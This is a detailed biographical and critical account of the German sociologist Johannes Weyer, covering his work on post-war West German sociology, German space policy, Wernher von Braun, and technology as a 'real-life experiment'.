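# Johannes Weyer: a career in the sociology of science and technology

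## Career from Marburg to Dortmund, and an archival study of West German sociology

Johannes Weyer (born 1956 in Idar-Oberstein) is a German sociologist who held the chair of sociology of technology (*Techniksoziologie*) at Dortmund from 2002 to 2022. Sociologists of technology study how companies, ministries, engineers and users produce and steer technology, and how technology changes social life. Much of Weyer's work concerns socio-technical systems: people, organisations, rules and machines that work only in combination, as in air traffic or a power grid. He began in a neighbouring field, the sociology of science, which is the study of how institutions, money and political interests affect what scientists come to know. His first book was an archival history of West German sociology after 1945.

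### Posts and dates

Weyer studied and took his doctorate in Marburg. He then moved to Bielefeld University, where he wrote most of his early papers. The IFZ profile *Weyer, Johannes* lists him there from 1984 to 1999, first as a research assistant, later as a lecturer and as a Heisenberg fellow of the German Research Foundation (DFG). Heisenberg fellowships support researchers who qualify for a professorship but do not yet have one. During these years he also held temporary chairs in Bamberg and Dortmund.

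Sources differ on the years of Weyer's doctorate and his habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that German universities traditionally require of professors. Weyer submitted his dissertation in February 1983 and defended it on 9 June, according to his preface to the published version, *Westdeutsche Soziologie 1945-1960* (1984). The KrimDok catalogue entry *Weyer, Johannes 1956-* dates the doctorate to 1984, the year the book was published. His habilitation, on West German spaceflight from 1945 to 1965, is dated 1991 in both KrimDok and the IFZ profile, and 1990 elsewhere.

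In autumn 1988 Weyer presented a paper on crewed spaceflight at Bielefeld's research unit for science studies, the USP Wissenschaftsforschung, and at three other institutes, in West Berlin, East Berlin and Cologne. When he published it as *«Reden über Technik» als Strategie sozialer Innovation* (1989), he thanked Wolfgang Krohn, Günter Küppers, Peter Weingart, Bernward Joerges, Uwe Schimank and Uta Meier in a footnote. Krohn, Küppers and Weingart were at Bielefeld, where Weingart had been professor of sociology since 1973, according to Universität Bielefeld's page *Prof. em. Dr. Peter Weingart*.

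The paper's borrowings are better evidence of influence than its acknowledgements, since authors thank people for many reasons. Weyer took his concept of a social system partly from Krohn and Küppers, and he used Weingart's idea that "non-technical orientations" can throw a technical design into crisis. Joerges supplied the phrase "talking about technology" in the paper's title. Weingart, like Weyer, was by then working on technology as well as science, and in the same year he published the collection *Technik als sozialer Prozess* ("technology as a social process", 1989).

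From 2000 to 2002 Weyer headed eLog, a consulting centre for logistics and transport at FTK, a telecommunications research institute in Dortmund. With Kurt Monse he wrote an expert report on production and logistics in the internet economy for the German parliament's technology-assessment office. Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences, usually to advise politicians. According to *E-Commerce* (Riehm, Petermann and colleagues, 2002), the office advises the Bundestag and its committees on social and technical change. IFZ lists Thomas Petermann's *Innovationsbedingungen des E-Commerce* (2001) as the published form of the report. Petermann signed it as author, but he wrote in the preface that it built largely on Monse and Weyer and would not have been possible without them.

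In one of Monse and Weyer's examples, which Petermann took over, two people buy a sofa. The first chooses from swatches in a furniture shop and waits six to eight weeks for a sofa that takes a few days to make, because it travels from factory to warehouse to dealer before reaching the living room. The second configures a sofa in an online showroom, and the order goes straight into the manufacturer's planning system, which sets a delivery date and passes the data on to suppliers and hauliers. In the second case somebody has to coordinate the whole chain, and Monse and Weyer argued that logistics firms, which used to store and carry goods, were partly taking over that job.

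They also saw the risks. German carmakers were doing only about 24 per cent of their production themselves, and Dell was turning over its stock every six days. Companies that buy in so much, hold so little stock and coordinate in real time have no slack, so a fault that interrupts the flow of materials spreads through the network and can halt it. This is already a problem about a socio-technical system, though the report was commissioned advice and much of its evidence came from business surveys and consultants' studies. Weyer later returned to the subject as an academic. The DFG project page *Professor Dr. Johannes Weyer* lists him as head of a completed project on people and technology in logistics.

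In 2002 he took up the chair at the University of Dortmund (TU Dortmund since 2007). He retired from active service in 2022. According to the university's *Research area sociology of technology*, it then divided his department into a senior professorship of sustainable mobility, which Weyer holds, and a research area for the sociology of technology at the Sozialforschungsstelle, the university's social research centre.

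TU Dortmund's staff page *Professor Dr. Johannes Weyer* gives his title as "Senior Professor". A senior professorship is a new appointment after retirement, normally for a limited term, to continue agreed research or teaching. An emeritus professor, by contrast, keeps the title and some academic rights but has no regular duties. Weyer has remained active in the role. In 2023, TU Dortmund reported the closing event of a project on sustainable mobility in the Ruhr, a lecture by him on modelling how people travel, and a talk on the pros and cons of modern spaceflight.

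### The dissertation

In his dissertation, Weyer examined how far forces outside a science shape its development. One of its three subjects was the Sozialforschungsstelle, where he now has his office. His supervisor, the Marburg political scientist Reinhard Kühnl, wrote in his preface to the book that it was common to assert in general terms that society conditions science, but hard to show it in a particular case.

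Weyer reasoned that outsiders can steer a science only if its own research logic leaves it more than one way to develop. A historian who suspects outside influence therefore has to find the alternatives that were open at the time, such as competing theories, and work out why one of them won. Weyer looked for the answer on three levels: ideas, institutions (associations, institutes, journals and their money), and interests in the wider society. He declined to explain any one of the three entirely by another. Sociology adds a complication because society is both the condition under which sociologists work and the thing they study.

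Weyer's first case was the German Sociological Association (Deutsche Gesellschaft für Soziologie, DGS), the professional body of academic sociologists. The second was the Sozialforschungsstelle, a research institute outside the ordinary university departments, founded in 1946. He compiled tables of its departments, staff, funding and projects, so readers can compare what its members wrote with who paid for it. The last case was the science policy of the American occupation between 1945 and 1953, including the "re-education" programme, academic exchanges and the role of the Rockefeller Foundation.

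Weyer's material was largely new. He thanked the archivists of the Sozialforschungsstelle and of the US embassy in Bonn, and above all the sociologist M. Rainer Lepsius, who had given him access to the DGS archive. Such papers show what sociologists hoped to do for industry or government, but finding out whether anyone acted on their results would have required a separate study of effects, which he did not attempt. He also did not offer a new theory of science, which he thought would require many more case studies.

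### Whom the Americans helped

Weyer's 1986 essay *Der 'Bürgerkrieg in der Soziologie'* ("the civil war in sociology") found that the occupation authorities supported Leopold von Wiese in the German Sociological Association (DGS). Many historians of sociology in the early 1980s described the discipline's post-war development as Americanisation. Helmut Schelsky, one of the most influential West German sociologists of the time, had already called the upswing of empirical research a missionary success of American sociology. If Americanisation fully explained that development, one would expect the authorities to have supported sociologists who did surveys instead.

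Von Wiese, who was nearly seventy, had been an officer of the association before 1933. He refounded it at Bad Godesberg on 5 April 1946 and had opened a national congress in Frankfurt by September. His sociology was a formal doctrine of human relationships he had developed in the 1920s. At Frankfurt he told his colleagues to give up speculation for observation, then described Nazism as a plague that had fallen on people from outside, "a metaphysical mystery" that sociologists could not touch. Weyer fairly comments that this was itself pure speculation, since von Wiese relied on his own selective impressions and had no survey evidence. The only part of his remarks that struck Weyer as American was a vision of a "secular Vatican", a giant store of data on every social process.

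Von Wiese's contact with the Americans began with a letter of 25 July 1945. Pitirim Sorokin, a leading sociologist at Harvard and an old acquaintance, sent him Edward Hartshorne's address and advised him: "He can be very useful and would be glad to help you." Hartshorne had been Sorokin's assistant and was now the officer responsible for higher education in the American zone. He attended the Godesberg meeting and urged the Germans to risk a congress. The association's treasurer, Heinz Sauermann, recalled in the printed proceedings that Hartshorne had encouraged them not to overestimate how difficult the formalities would be.

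Max Graf zu Solms, a member of the board, applied to the Hessian education ministry for permission for the association only on 31 August 1946, months after its founding and less than three weeks before the congress. He wrote that Hartshorne had already agreed. Hartshorne was dead by then; he had been shot on the autobahn near Nuremberg that August. A year later his post went to Howard P. Becker, an American pupil of von Wiese's, and the good relations continued.

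Weyer argues that the American officers could do this because, until about 1947 or 1948, they had few binding instructions on education beyond the denazification rules. They were also social scientists, and when their political mission conflicted with their wish to revive scholarship, they chose scholarship. Hartshorne came from Sorokin's traditional school, and Becker was closer to the German-influenced American sociology of the 1920s than to survey research, so they helped the kind of sociologist they knew. Von Wiese's theory was also too abstract to violate any denazification rule, although he had publicly offered his discipline's services to the Nazi regime in 1934. His possible rivals were still abroad, René König in Switzerland and Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer in the United States.

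The documents support some of these claims better than others. Sorokin's letter proves that there was an introduction, but it cannot show that this undoubtedly opened every door in the American offices, as Weyer writes. The application to the ministry is also harder to interpret than he suggests. Solms wanted a permit, so he had every reason to play up Hartshorne's consent. By Weyer's dating, Solms had known of the killing for a few days when he wrote to von Wiese on 1 September, so he probably knew on 31 August that Hartshorne could no longer confirm anything.

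Almost all the testimony about Hartshorne's help comes from the Germans who benefited from it. Weyer relied mainly on two German archives, the DGS's and the Sozialforschungsstelle's, and quotes nothing by Hartshorne. The help is still hard to doubt, because Sauermann and von Wiese acknowledged it in print. Solms, who had no need to impress von Wiese, also wrote in his private letter of 1 September that Hartshorne had worked intensively for the congress and that his death was a blow to it. The motive is much less certain, because Weyer infers it from the officers' academic backgrounds.

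The finding rules out the idea that the occupiers replaced the old German sociology with their own questionnaire-based research. In the first years, they did close to the opposite within the association that represented the academic discipline. The finding is compatible with American influence elsewhere or later. Rockefeller money paid for much of the Sozialforschungsstelle's work around 1951, and König, who became a dominant figure in the DGS after 1955, had an openly American programme.

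### The "civil war" and its paper trail

Some Germans already thought von Wiese far too American. In a letter of May 1951, Gunther Ipsen, a professor under the Nazis, mocked the *Feld-Wald-und-Wiesensoziologen* who had established themselves after the war, a pun on von Wiese's name and the German for "run-of-the-mill". Ipsen spoke of a "civil war in sociology". In April 1951 he and others, several of them compromised by their work before 1945, had founded a German section of the Institut International de Sociologie (IIS), an old scholarly society that the Italian Corrado Gini had revived in competition with the new International Sociological Association, to which the DGS belonged.

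The quarrel became open in 1958, when the IIS held its congress in Nuremberg despite attempts by König and Helmuth Plessner, von Wiese's successor as president, to stop it. Schelsky resigned from the DGS board in April 1959. He first blamed the programme of the coming congress but then, according to the board's minutes, said the real reason was the board's treatment of the IIS. The minutes are good evidence of what he told his colleagues, but they cannot establish whether he had other reasons.

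Letters were most useful to Weyer where they contradicted later memories. In 1958 von Wiese claimed that he had been hoodwinked in 1951 and that there had been no talk of a proper German section. Weyer could show that this was false because the organisers' invitation to von Wiese, dated 16 March 1951, survives. He could not establish what the DGS members decided about the section at Mainz that September, because the minutes are missing and the participants' memories differed depending on which side they were on. Von Wiese reported at the time that the meeting had approved his view that membership of the section was incompatible with membership of the DGS. Weyer finds it unbelievable that von Wiese ever seriously held so hard a line, but he has no document that contradicts the report.

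In one passage Weyer seems to push his evidence too far. In February 1951 von Wiese wrote to the sociologist Theodor Geiger that the Italian and German efforts were "neo-fascist" in tendency. In June he told Hans Freyer, the section's spokesman, that he wished he could say yes to it without reservation. Weyer concludes that the first passage can really only have come from König, but admits that he cannot see why König, who had plenty of influence of his own, would have acted so indirectly. Von Wiese may simply have written both passages himself and told each correspondent what he wanted to hear, which would fit the essay's portrayal of him elsewhere as wavering. Weyer is more guarded about why the IIS group went on the offensive in 1957. He thinks it was because the DGS had taken a liberal turn two years earlier, but says he has no direct proof.

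Weyer's broadest conclusion is that American policy helped to restore a conservative profession, in which some sociologists with a Nazi past carried on under the new label of "empirical sociology". His main example is Karl Valentin Müller, who wrote on race and the superiority of "German blood" before 1945 and on the selection of gifted pupils afterwards. Müller's career is well documented, but the claim that his ideas stayed the same relies heavily on the titles of Müller's publications and projects, and a reader would want to see more of the texts.

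Later historians have mostly debated the related question of whether Nazi Germany had any real empirical sociology for the post-war discipline to inherit. In *Die DGS und der Nationalsozialismus*, Schauer and van Dyk (2010) count Weyer's 1984 studies among the important contributions to the reappraisal that began in the 1980s, and cite him among those who held that empirical research became more professional under the regime. They also report the objection of the sociologist Erwin Scheuch, who wrote in 2000 that nobody becomes an empirical sociologist by drawing up tables for a Nazi planning body. The dispute is partly about what counts as research. Schauer and van Dyk argue that there was some continuity, because several of the institutes, with their staff and methods, found a place in social science after 1945.

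Schauer and van Dyk correct the older history on one point directly relevant to Weyer's essay. Weyer wrote that the DGS had shut down in 1934 in dubious circumstances that were still largely unexplained. Drawing on the papers of Ferdinand Tönnies, its president in 1933, they reject von Wiese's account that the board had pushed Tönnies out for his own protection. In August 1933 the council, with von Wiese as secretary, had voted by a large majority to make a connection with the Nazi movement easier, a decision it later withdrew. The association also survived in name after 1934, as co-publisher of a Nazi-oriented journal until 1936. The statutes that von Wiese's refounded association adopted in 1946 denied full membership to "personalities abroad", which in practice meant the colleagues whom the Nazis had driven out.

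## Case histories of West German space policy and the life of Wernher von Braun

After his first book, on who had influenced a science, Weyer turned to spaceflight while at Bielefeld. The Allies banned rocket research in Germany in 1945, yet twenty years later the Federal Republic had a research ministry, a subsidised aerospace industry and a share in Europe's joint space programme. Weyer explained how this happened in *Akteurstrategien und strukturelle Eigendynamiken* (1993), part of which had been his habilitation thesis. He gave a shorter English account in a chapter for Schimank and Stucke's *Coping with Trouble* (1994), a collection on how researchers deal with political interference.

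The German title joins two ideas, the strategies of actors and the dynamics that structures develop on their own. For Weyer, an actor can be a person or an organization, such as a ministry, an association or a research institute. Actors pursue their own interests in the way that looks best at the time, even if it may seem unwise later. Those who cannot reach their goals alone look for partners, who usually want something else from the same project. Weyer calls the resulting alliance an actor network. He notes that he means something different from the similar term made famous by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who counted machines and other objects among the actors.

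The second idea is that an actor network can start to constrain its own members. An institute that has expanded on federal money, for example, can refuse the ministry's next condition only by giving up the expansion, so it accepts, and the condition after that is harder to refuse. Keeping the network going becomes an aim in itself. Weyer calls the typical outcome "successful failure", meaning that the founders get at least part of what they wanted, along with consequences that they did not want and can no longer stop.

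### From rocket clubs to a research ministry

The first organisations were private clubs, which the Allied ban did not cover. Enthusiasts founded the Society for Space Research (Gesellschaft für Weltraumforschung, GfW) in 1948 and worked to improve the rocket's reputation. The engineer Eugen Sänger, one of its leading figures, had designed a rocket-powered bomber that the Luftwaffe studied from 1937. In 1949 he wrote that rockets were "not only weapons, but also instruments of peaceful research". He also described spaceflight as a form of transport, which gave the Federal Ministry of Transport a reason to pay for it. The minister, Hans-Christoph Seebohm, wanted research institutes under federal control, although the constitution left science largely to the federal states (Länder). In 1954, with the ban still in force, the society and the ministry set up an institute for jet propulsion in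 Stuttgart, with Sänger as director.

That alliance collapsed within a few years. By the early 1960s the government in Bonn wanted to avoid any impression that it was building rockets on its own, perhaps for military use. Sänger was pursuing a national rocket programme, and he also accepted a lucrative Egyptian offer to help develop medium-range missiles. The largest of the aeronautics institutes, the Deutsche Versuchsanstalt für Luftfahrt (DVL), took over what remained of Sänger's institute.

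The DVL had survived the occupation differently, as a registered association, the same legal form as a sports club. In 1947 the American military government certified that the Allies had not dissolved it, though research remained forbidden. Friedrich Seewald, one of its leading members, kept a small staff together at his university institute in Aachen. The aeronautics researchers then gained the support of Leo Brandt, under-secretary in the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, who considered aviation a key technology for a modern economy. On 23 January 1952 the state's parliament voted to pay for new institutes at Mülheim and Bad Godesberg, and Bavaria soon copied the policy. But in 1956 the DVL asked for 60 million marks over five years on top of its regular budget, and the Länder were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

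Seebohm's ministry had the money, but it wanted the six independent institutes to coordinate their work and eventually merge, since each would otherwise need its own wind tunnel and test stand. The institutes wanted the money but resisted merging. Three of them formed a loose "community of interests" in 1955. All six set up a joint council in 1956, but its legal form was so unclear that the ministry could not distribute funds through it. In 1959 they founded an umbrella association, the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Flugwissenschaften (DGF), whose statute gave the government a means of control. The full merger in 1969 created the organisation now called DLR, the German Aerospace Center.

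In 1960 Britain and France proposed a European space organisation, and in June 1961 Bonn decided to take part. Researchers who had asked for more money for aeronautics now heard that there was plenty of money for space. The DGF and the aviation industry formed a committee, which took until July 1962 to produce a very preliminary programme. The DVL supported the DGF in public while looking for better partners. In November 1962 the DVL presented a detailed plan for a German satellite, drawn up with the aerospace company Bölkow and meteorologists from the University of Cologne.

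The plan helped Bölkow and the DVL because it would keep German money from flowing to French and British competitors. Weyer had pointed out in 1989 that the companies would rather have built rockets, a space station or a reusable transporter, but satellites were the one way to get Germany's European contributions back as orders. The industry had the support of the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, who wanted the state to build up high-technology companies. In December 1962 the government founded a ministry for scientific research and put it in charge of space. Foreign partners had contributed to this decision, since NASA would negotiate only with government agencies and West Germany had no suitable one. Seebohm's ministry, which had done much to create the field, eventually lost all responsibility for it.

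By 1965 the DVL again had as many staff as in 1935. Weyer calls the institutes' history a brilliant success story whose winner "had lost so much of its former identity that it felt like a loser".

### How far one case reaches

Dated votes, budgets and foundings document the sequence of events well. Showing that the network itself drove its members along is harder, because the biggest turn came from Sputnik and the British and French proposal, which nobody in the German aeronautics network caused. Weyer concedes this and classes such events as external trouble, but without them the ministry and the institutes might have gone on arguing about wind tunnels for years. The network better explains why the institutes did not withdraw in 1961. By then they depended on federal money, and they could not keep it if they refused the new subject.

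"Successful failure" is also difficult to refute, because over twenty years almost any organisation will get some of what it wanted and dislike some of the other outcomes. A founding member that stayed in the network, gained from it and was content would count against the idea. Bölkow comes close, since it became the country's leading aerospace company. Weyer counts the aerospace industry as a mixed case, but in the English chapter he describes mostly its gains.

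Schimank and Stucke set Weyer's case beside nine others, from British biomedical research to the East German Academy of Sciences. They conclude from it that a successful response to trouble may itself lead to the next trouble. Not all the other cases follow this pattern. In French agricultural research the trouble was sometimes only staged, and luck helped physicists in Berlin whose reactor was under threat. All ten cases concern research bodies in political difficulties, so even together they cannot show how often networks trap their founders, but a single case can show that this happens and refute the view that a technology wins simply because it is technically the best.

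Trischler (2002) tells much the same story in *The “Triple Helix” of Space*, a short history published by the European Space Agency (ESA), but gives politics the dominant role because the state was for a long time the only sponsor and only customer of space technology. He adds that the memory of Peenemünde, where the Nazi regime had developed its rockets, made German politicians prefer international projects, while scientists and companies wanted a strong national programme. Trischler's view of the state's role can be true even if, as Weyer argues, nobody was in control, because his "state" includes the same Länder and ministries that push one another aside in Weyer's account. Their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, since Trischler cites Weyer's book for the rocket societies, Sänger's institute and Strauß's policy.

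Trischler also describes actors who hardly appear in Weyer's English account. American companies placed most of the research contracts at Sänger's institute. Bölkow owed its early lead to an anti-tank missile, which the forerunner of the defence ministry commissioned in late 1953, when the United States wanted German industry to contribute to NATO. A separate community of astrophysicists around Ludwig Biermann and Reimar Lüst at the Max Planck Society later carried out the German part of Europe's scientific space programme. These actors are easy to miss in a history that starts from the aeronautics institutes. Brandau's *Raketenträume* (2018) supports Weyer on the rocket clubs' publicity. The public distrusted the newly peaceful visions of spaceflight after the war, so the clubs had good reason to work on their image.

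### "Talking about technology"

Weyer's 1989 essay concerns a decision that was still too recent for its outcome to be known. On 10 November 1987 the research ministers of ESA's member states adopted a programme up to the year 2000. It included the heavy rocket Ariane 5, a small shuttle called Hermes to carry astronauts, and a set of orbiting laboratories and platforms, among them Columbus. Weyer compared the programme's scale to that of nuclear power.

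Weyer argued that no single group could have started anything so large. Scientists expect findings from a technology, companies expect profits, and politicians expect power or votes. When a machine exists only on paper, all of them can read their own interests into it and still believe they are discussing the same thing. Its promoter can therefore recruit allies by talking about it, restating his own problem in the language of the people he needs.

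The space industry had to make profits from products with hardly any commercial market. In 1984 its association asked the government for a large new programme and called it "investments in the future". A politician who rejected it risked appearing to neglect the future. Similarly, applied space scientists could borrow the argument of European autonomy from a debate about high technology, and it helped them compete with other space research for funds.

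According to Weyer, the coalition formed around the research institute of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). It brought together people from politics, science, industry and the military, and cleared their plans with ministry officials in advance. In a 1986 study it recommended that Europe become a "space power of the 21st century", with crewed flight as the symbol that would win public support. Weyer criticised this as an *All-Machts-Vision*, a pun on omnipotence and outer space.

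Weyer's best evidence comes from the rejected alternatives. The engineer Harry Ruppe had proposed putting simple capsules on the existing Ariane 4 rocket, which Weyer thought was undoubtedly the quickest and easiest way to fly European astronauts. As late as 1984–85, German industry and the big research centres considered Hermes unnecessary, and they dropped their objection only after politicians had committed to it as a Franco-German project. Similarly, around 1972 West Germany abandoned a space transporter that had already reached wind-tunnel tests and model flights. It built the Spacelab laboratory for the American shuttle instead, mainly because the government wanted to keep working with the United States.

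These episodes show that engineering did not settle the matter, but they are weaker evidence that talk did. Weyer does not examine whether Ruppe's capsules would have served all the purposes of Hermes, and he says that the American missile-defence programme of 1983 and the American invitation to join a space station in 1984 had set off the German debate. The most interesting test is the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, who first opposed giving crewed flight priority and later promoted it eagerly. Weyer attributes the change to the lack of a rival coalition for Riesenhuber to join. That is plausible, but an instruction from the chancellor would have looked the same from outside, and distinguishing the two would require the government's internal papers.

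Weyer ends the essay by arguing that if the way people negotiate a technology affects its design, an analyst assessing the technology can partly predict its consequences from the negotiations, before it is built. He cites the American political scientist John Logsdon, who had traced the technical failure of the shuttle *Challenger* to errors in the political process that were known before the accident. Weyer expected the European programme's costs to rise and its benefits to shrink.

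He was partly right. ESA gave up Hermes in the early 1990s, and Columbus went into orbit in 2008 as a single module of the International Space Station. But the same coalition produced Ariane 5, which launched commercial and scientific satellites for more than 25 years. Large projects overrun their budgets so often that a general forecast of higher costs is weak evidence for any particular theory. To be useful for assessment, the method would have had to show in advance that Hermes was at greater risk of failure than Ariane.

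Weyer continued to apply the approach in a 1992 expert report for the Bundestag's technology-assessment office, where he examined whether a planned spaceplane, named after Sänger, was an instrument of German great-power politics. His 1999 essay on space and technology assessment opens at Peenemünde in May 1943, with a comparison between the cheap flying bomb and the A4 rocket, later known as the V2. The example suits his approach because two devices for much the same purpose were available at the same time.

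His working paper *Die Raumfahrtpolitik des Bundesforschungsministeriums* (2005) continues the history of the research ministry's space policy up to that year. With the political scientist Volker Schneider, he later studied how space fit into the German government's High-Tech Strategy. They attributed the strategy's preference for large technical systems to rivalry between national ministries, the growing role of the European Union, and worldwide competition over markets and security. Foreign powers are part of this explanation, whereas in the 1989 essay they had mostly provided occasions for German manoeuvres.

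### The biography of Wernher von Braun

Weyer's *Wernher von Braun* (1999) is a paperback of about 150 pages in Rowohlt's series of short biographies. Von Braun (1912–1977) led the development of the V2 for Nazi Germany, then built rockets for the US Army, including the nuclear-armed Redstone, and later worked on the Moon landing at NASA. Weyer argues that von Braun wanted to fly to the Moon and would serve any power that gave him the means. The space-policy studies describe a similar pattern, in which somebody with a project looks for partners who want something else from it. Trischler notes, for example, that the German army wanted rockets because the Treaty of Versailles had banned heavy artillery but did not mention rockets.

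Weyer begins with *Lunetta*, a story that von Braun wrote at seventeen for a school magazine. A rocket plane picks up two stranded polar explorers and takes them to a space station. The station's crew of specialists watches over the Earth and can change its weather with a mirror 350 metres across. Weyer remarks that this is a costly detour for two men who need a hospital. He concludes that rocketry was an end in itself for von Braun, who never questioned it. He also sees in the crew the beginnings of a technocratic outlook, in which experts govern because of what they know and parliaments become more or less superfluous.

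This is a lot to infer from a schoolboy's story. The detour clearly serves the plot, since without it the reader would never see the station. The commander also warns his guests that a small mistake with the mirror could start a forest fire or something much worse, so the young von Braun had given some thought to consequences. Weyer uses the story partly because few original documents survive from von Braun's youth. He acknowledges this problem elsewhere, admitting in a note that he can only repeat the legend of von Braun launching a cart with fireworks rockets in Berlin, because the sources disagree about when it happened.

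The chapter on the Raketenflugplatz, the amateur rocket field that opened in Berlin in September 1930, is better supported. The group was always short of money, so its manager, Rudolf Nebel, built with whatever he could get for free, which is why the first rocket, Mirak, had its motor at the nose. Mirak rose to 500 metres at most, sometimes before a paying audience. Weyer writes that the builders were often tempted to put on "shows" with half-finished rockets, because only successful launches kept the public and possible funders interested.

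In June 1932 von Braun wrote in the magazine *Umschau* that liquid-fuel rockets already reached 4,000 metres with ease, and that engineers could build one for 50 or 100 kilometres without particular difficulty. An A4 first reached 85 kilometres ten years later. He also proposed mail rockets, fast passenger flights and, eventually, a Moon rocket. The article is as clear an example of "talking about technology" as any in the 1989 essay, and its exaggeration can be measured. It did not bring in industry, which was holding back during the economic crisis, but the army took him on that December.

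Weyer devotes a chapter to slave labour in 1943 and 1944. His chronology records that von Braun applied to join the Nazi Party in November 1937 and entered the SS in May 1940. It also lists a request for concentration-camp prisoners for Peenemünde on 2 June 1943, but does not name the person who made it. The request came before the British bombed Peenemünde in August, so the use of prisoners cannot have begun as an emergency measure after the raid. In December production started at the Mittelwerk, where prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora camp built most of the V2s.

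If the rocket was an end in itself for von Braun, he need not have felt any special hatred to go along with this. But that explanation risks making him seem an unworldly dreamer whom others used. Weyer's reading of *Lunetta* is strained, but it helps counter that impression by crediting von Braun with political ideas of his own.

Rowohlt introduced its sample of the book with the American historian Michael Neufeld's verdict on von Braun, taken from the 1997 German edition of his history of Peenemünde. Neufeld wrote that von Braun had made a pact with the devil in order to build large rockets. He had found no sign that von Braun ever risked his own safety for the prisoners before the Gestapo arrested him in March 1944, or that their fate troubled his conscience in later decades. Neufeld's own biography, *Von Braun: Dreamer of Space, Engineer of War* (2007), is several times as long as Weyer's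 and is the better source for details of von Braun's conduct. Neufeld and Weyer agree on the main point, that von Braun's dream of spaceflight was real and he pursued it at other people's expense.

Rowohlt now sells the biography only as an e-book, but Rhino Publishing has brought out a licensed edition. TU Dortmund's announcement, *A new edition of the Wernher von Braun biography has been published*, was written in 2026, 49 years after von Braun's death. It says that the "colony" paradigm he created, in which humanity must go to the Moon, to Mars and ever farther, whatever the cost, is still firmly fixed in people's minds. "Created" is too strong, judging by Weyer's own book. Hermann Oberth had published plans for spaceflight in 1923, and the rocket enthusiasts whom von Braun joined in 1930 already had interplanetary travel as their goal. His contribution was to popularize the idea, above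 all in the United States, with a series in *Collier's* magazine in 1952 and a Disney television show in 1955.

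## Theory: society as a laboratory, social networks and the textbook Techniksoziologie

In his 1989 essay on European spaceflight, Weyer asked how people come to agree on a machine that exists only on paper. In *Gesellschaft als Labor* ("society as a laboratory"), published the same year, he and his Bielefeld colleague Wolfgang Krohn examined a later stage, when people are already using a technology but nobody yet knows how it will behave. They argued that the risk of scientific error then passes from the scientists to everyone else (Krohn and Weyer, 1989). An English version appeared as *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994).

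### The freedom to fail

Krohn and Weyer start from scientists' freedom to be wrong in a laboratory without being held responsible, which they trace to royal privileges of the seventeenth century. This freedom depends on two conditions. What researchers do in the laboratory must have practically no effect outside, because they can stop it, reverse it or keep it very small. Their theories must also stay within scientific debate until other scientists accept them. Neither condition ever holds completely. Darwinism and psychoanalysis, for example, affected religion and culture well beyond the universities. But where the conditions roughly hold, scientists can make more mistakes than people in any other institution, and Krohn and Weyer think this is why modern research has advanced so quickly.

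Laboratories also simplify the conditions under which theories are tested. A physicist does not give up a theory because the power failed during an experiment, but the designer of a nuclear power station needs a theory that covers power failures. Anyone who applies laboratory knowledge outside the laboratory therefore learns something new, even if the knowledge was sound.

In 1975, a worker looking for leaks with a candle started a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had not considered burning cable insulation as a possible cause of a major accident. When engineers repeated their simulations with this possibility included, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. They had learned about safety from the kind of event that safety research is supposed to prevent. Krohn and Weyer think this is unavoidable,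 because the theory of reactor safety can only be tested by accidents, which affect people outside the laboratory.

They used the terms "implicit experiment" and "real-life experiment" for cases in which somebody introduces a technology whose effects can be learned only by using it in society, but nobody calls this an experiment. To avoid applying the word to every social change, they set three conditions. The first is that there are hypotheses about future events. The second is a situation that can test them, in which somebody knows the relevant circumstances, varies some of them and observes the effects. The third is an organised research process with links to scientific institutions. No single person or organisation has to do all of this, so a chemical company, an army and a university can together carry out an experiment that none of them planned.

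### Dioxin as an experiment

Their longest case concerns dioxin, an unwanted by-product in weedkillers and wood preservatives that came onto the market around 1950. Workers developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, after an accident at a Monsanto plant in West Virginia in 1949 and during normal production at Boehringer in Hamburg. A scientist at the University of Hamburg identified the poison, which harmed a rabbit's ear even in a 0.001 per cent solution. Boehringer's engineers changed the process to produce much less of it, and in 1957 the company wrote to the other manufacturers about the danger and the remedy.

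Dow, one of the largest producers, filed the letter and forgot it. Production by the old method grew. Doctors found psychological disorders among workers in 1961, and the first customers reported chloracne in 1962. From 1961 to 1970 American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a mixture of two herbicides, over Vietnam, and American experts used data from the war to show that the herbicides caused birth defects. In 1970 Samuel Epstein, who had chaired a federal panel on pesticides and birth defects, warned that continued use would amount to a "large-scale human experiment". Krohn and Weyer comment that his warning in fact described what had happened. Dow's opponents complained in a later lawsuit that the company had done no research on long-term exposure, but Krohn and Weyer argue that "the exposure was the research process".

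Much of the harm may have had a simpler cause. Gill (1994), in *Die Vorverlegung der Folgenerkenntnis* ("recognising consequences earlier"), accepted their general thesis that research is no longer trial action without consequences once society becomes the laboratory, and added that the law therefore limits the freedom of science. But he gave a different account of the dioxin case. A Munich medical weekly had described chloracne in 1899, and a 1919 textbook listed vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach trouble. The chemist Wilhelm Sandermann, who described the most poisonous dioxin in the 1950s, could not publish his work in full because a federal ministry feared that armies might use the substance as a weapon. Gill also cited evidence of secret arrangements between companies, authorities and supposedly independent experts.

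According to Gill, the main problem was that people refused to acknowledge what they knew or could easily have found out. Krohn and Weyer's own account supports this, since Dow had the letter from Boehringer. They admit that irresponsible and even criminal conduct plays a part in some of their cases but call it secondary to their argument, though in the dioxin case it looks primary. Only some of the ignorance was genuine, for example about which doses cause which illnesses.

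Gill's other case is the ozone layer, which Krohn and Weyer present as a system so complex that nobody can predict how it will respond to interference. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage it, came into use in refrigerators around 1930 because they were safer than ammonia. By then scientists knew that the ozone layer existed and absorbed ultraviolet light. In 1932 the chemist Nannie Thornton showed that an electrical discharge splits CFCs and releases chlorine. According to Gill, the only measurements still missing were the strength of ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, obtained in 1957, and traces of CFCs in the air, obtained in 1973. The more important gap was that nobody had a reason to connect findings from several distant disciplines.

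Gill knows that this is easy to say in hindsight, but it matters which of them is right. If only use can reveal a danger, people have to decide whether to run the experiment at all, whereas if the danger could have been found in advance, they need somebody whose job is to look for it. Gill wanted this job, which he called "science assessment", because technology assessment usually starts after companies have invested, when the damage may already be done.

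### How much of an experiment?

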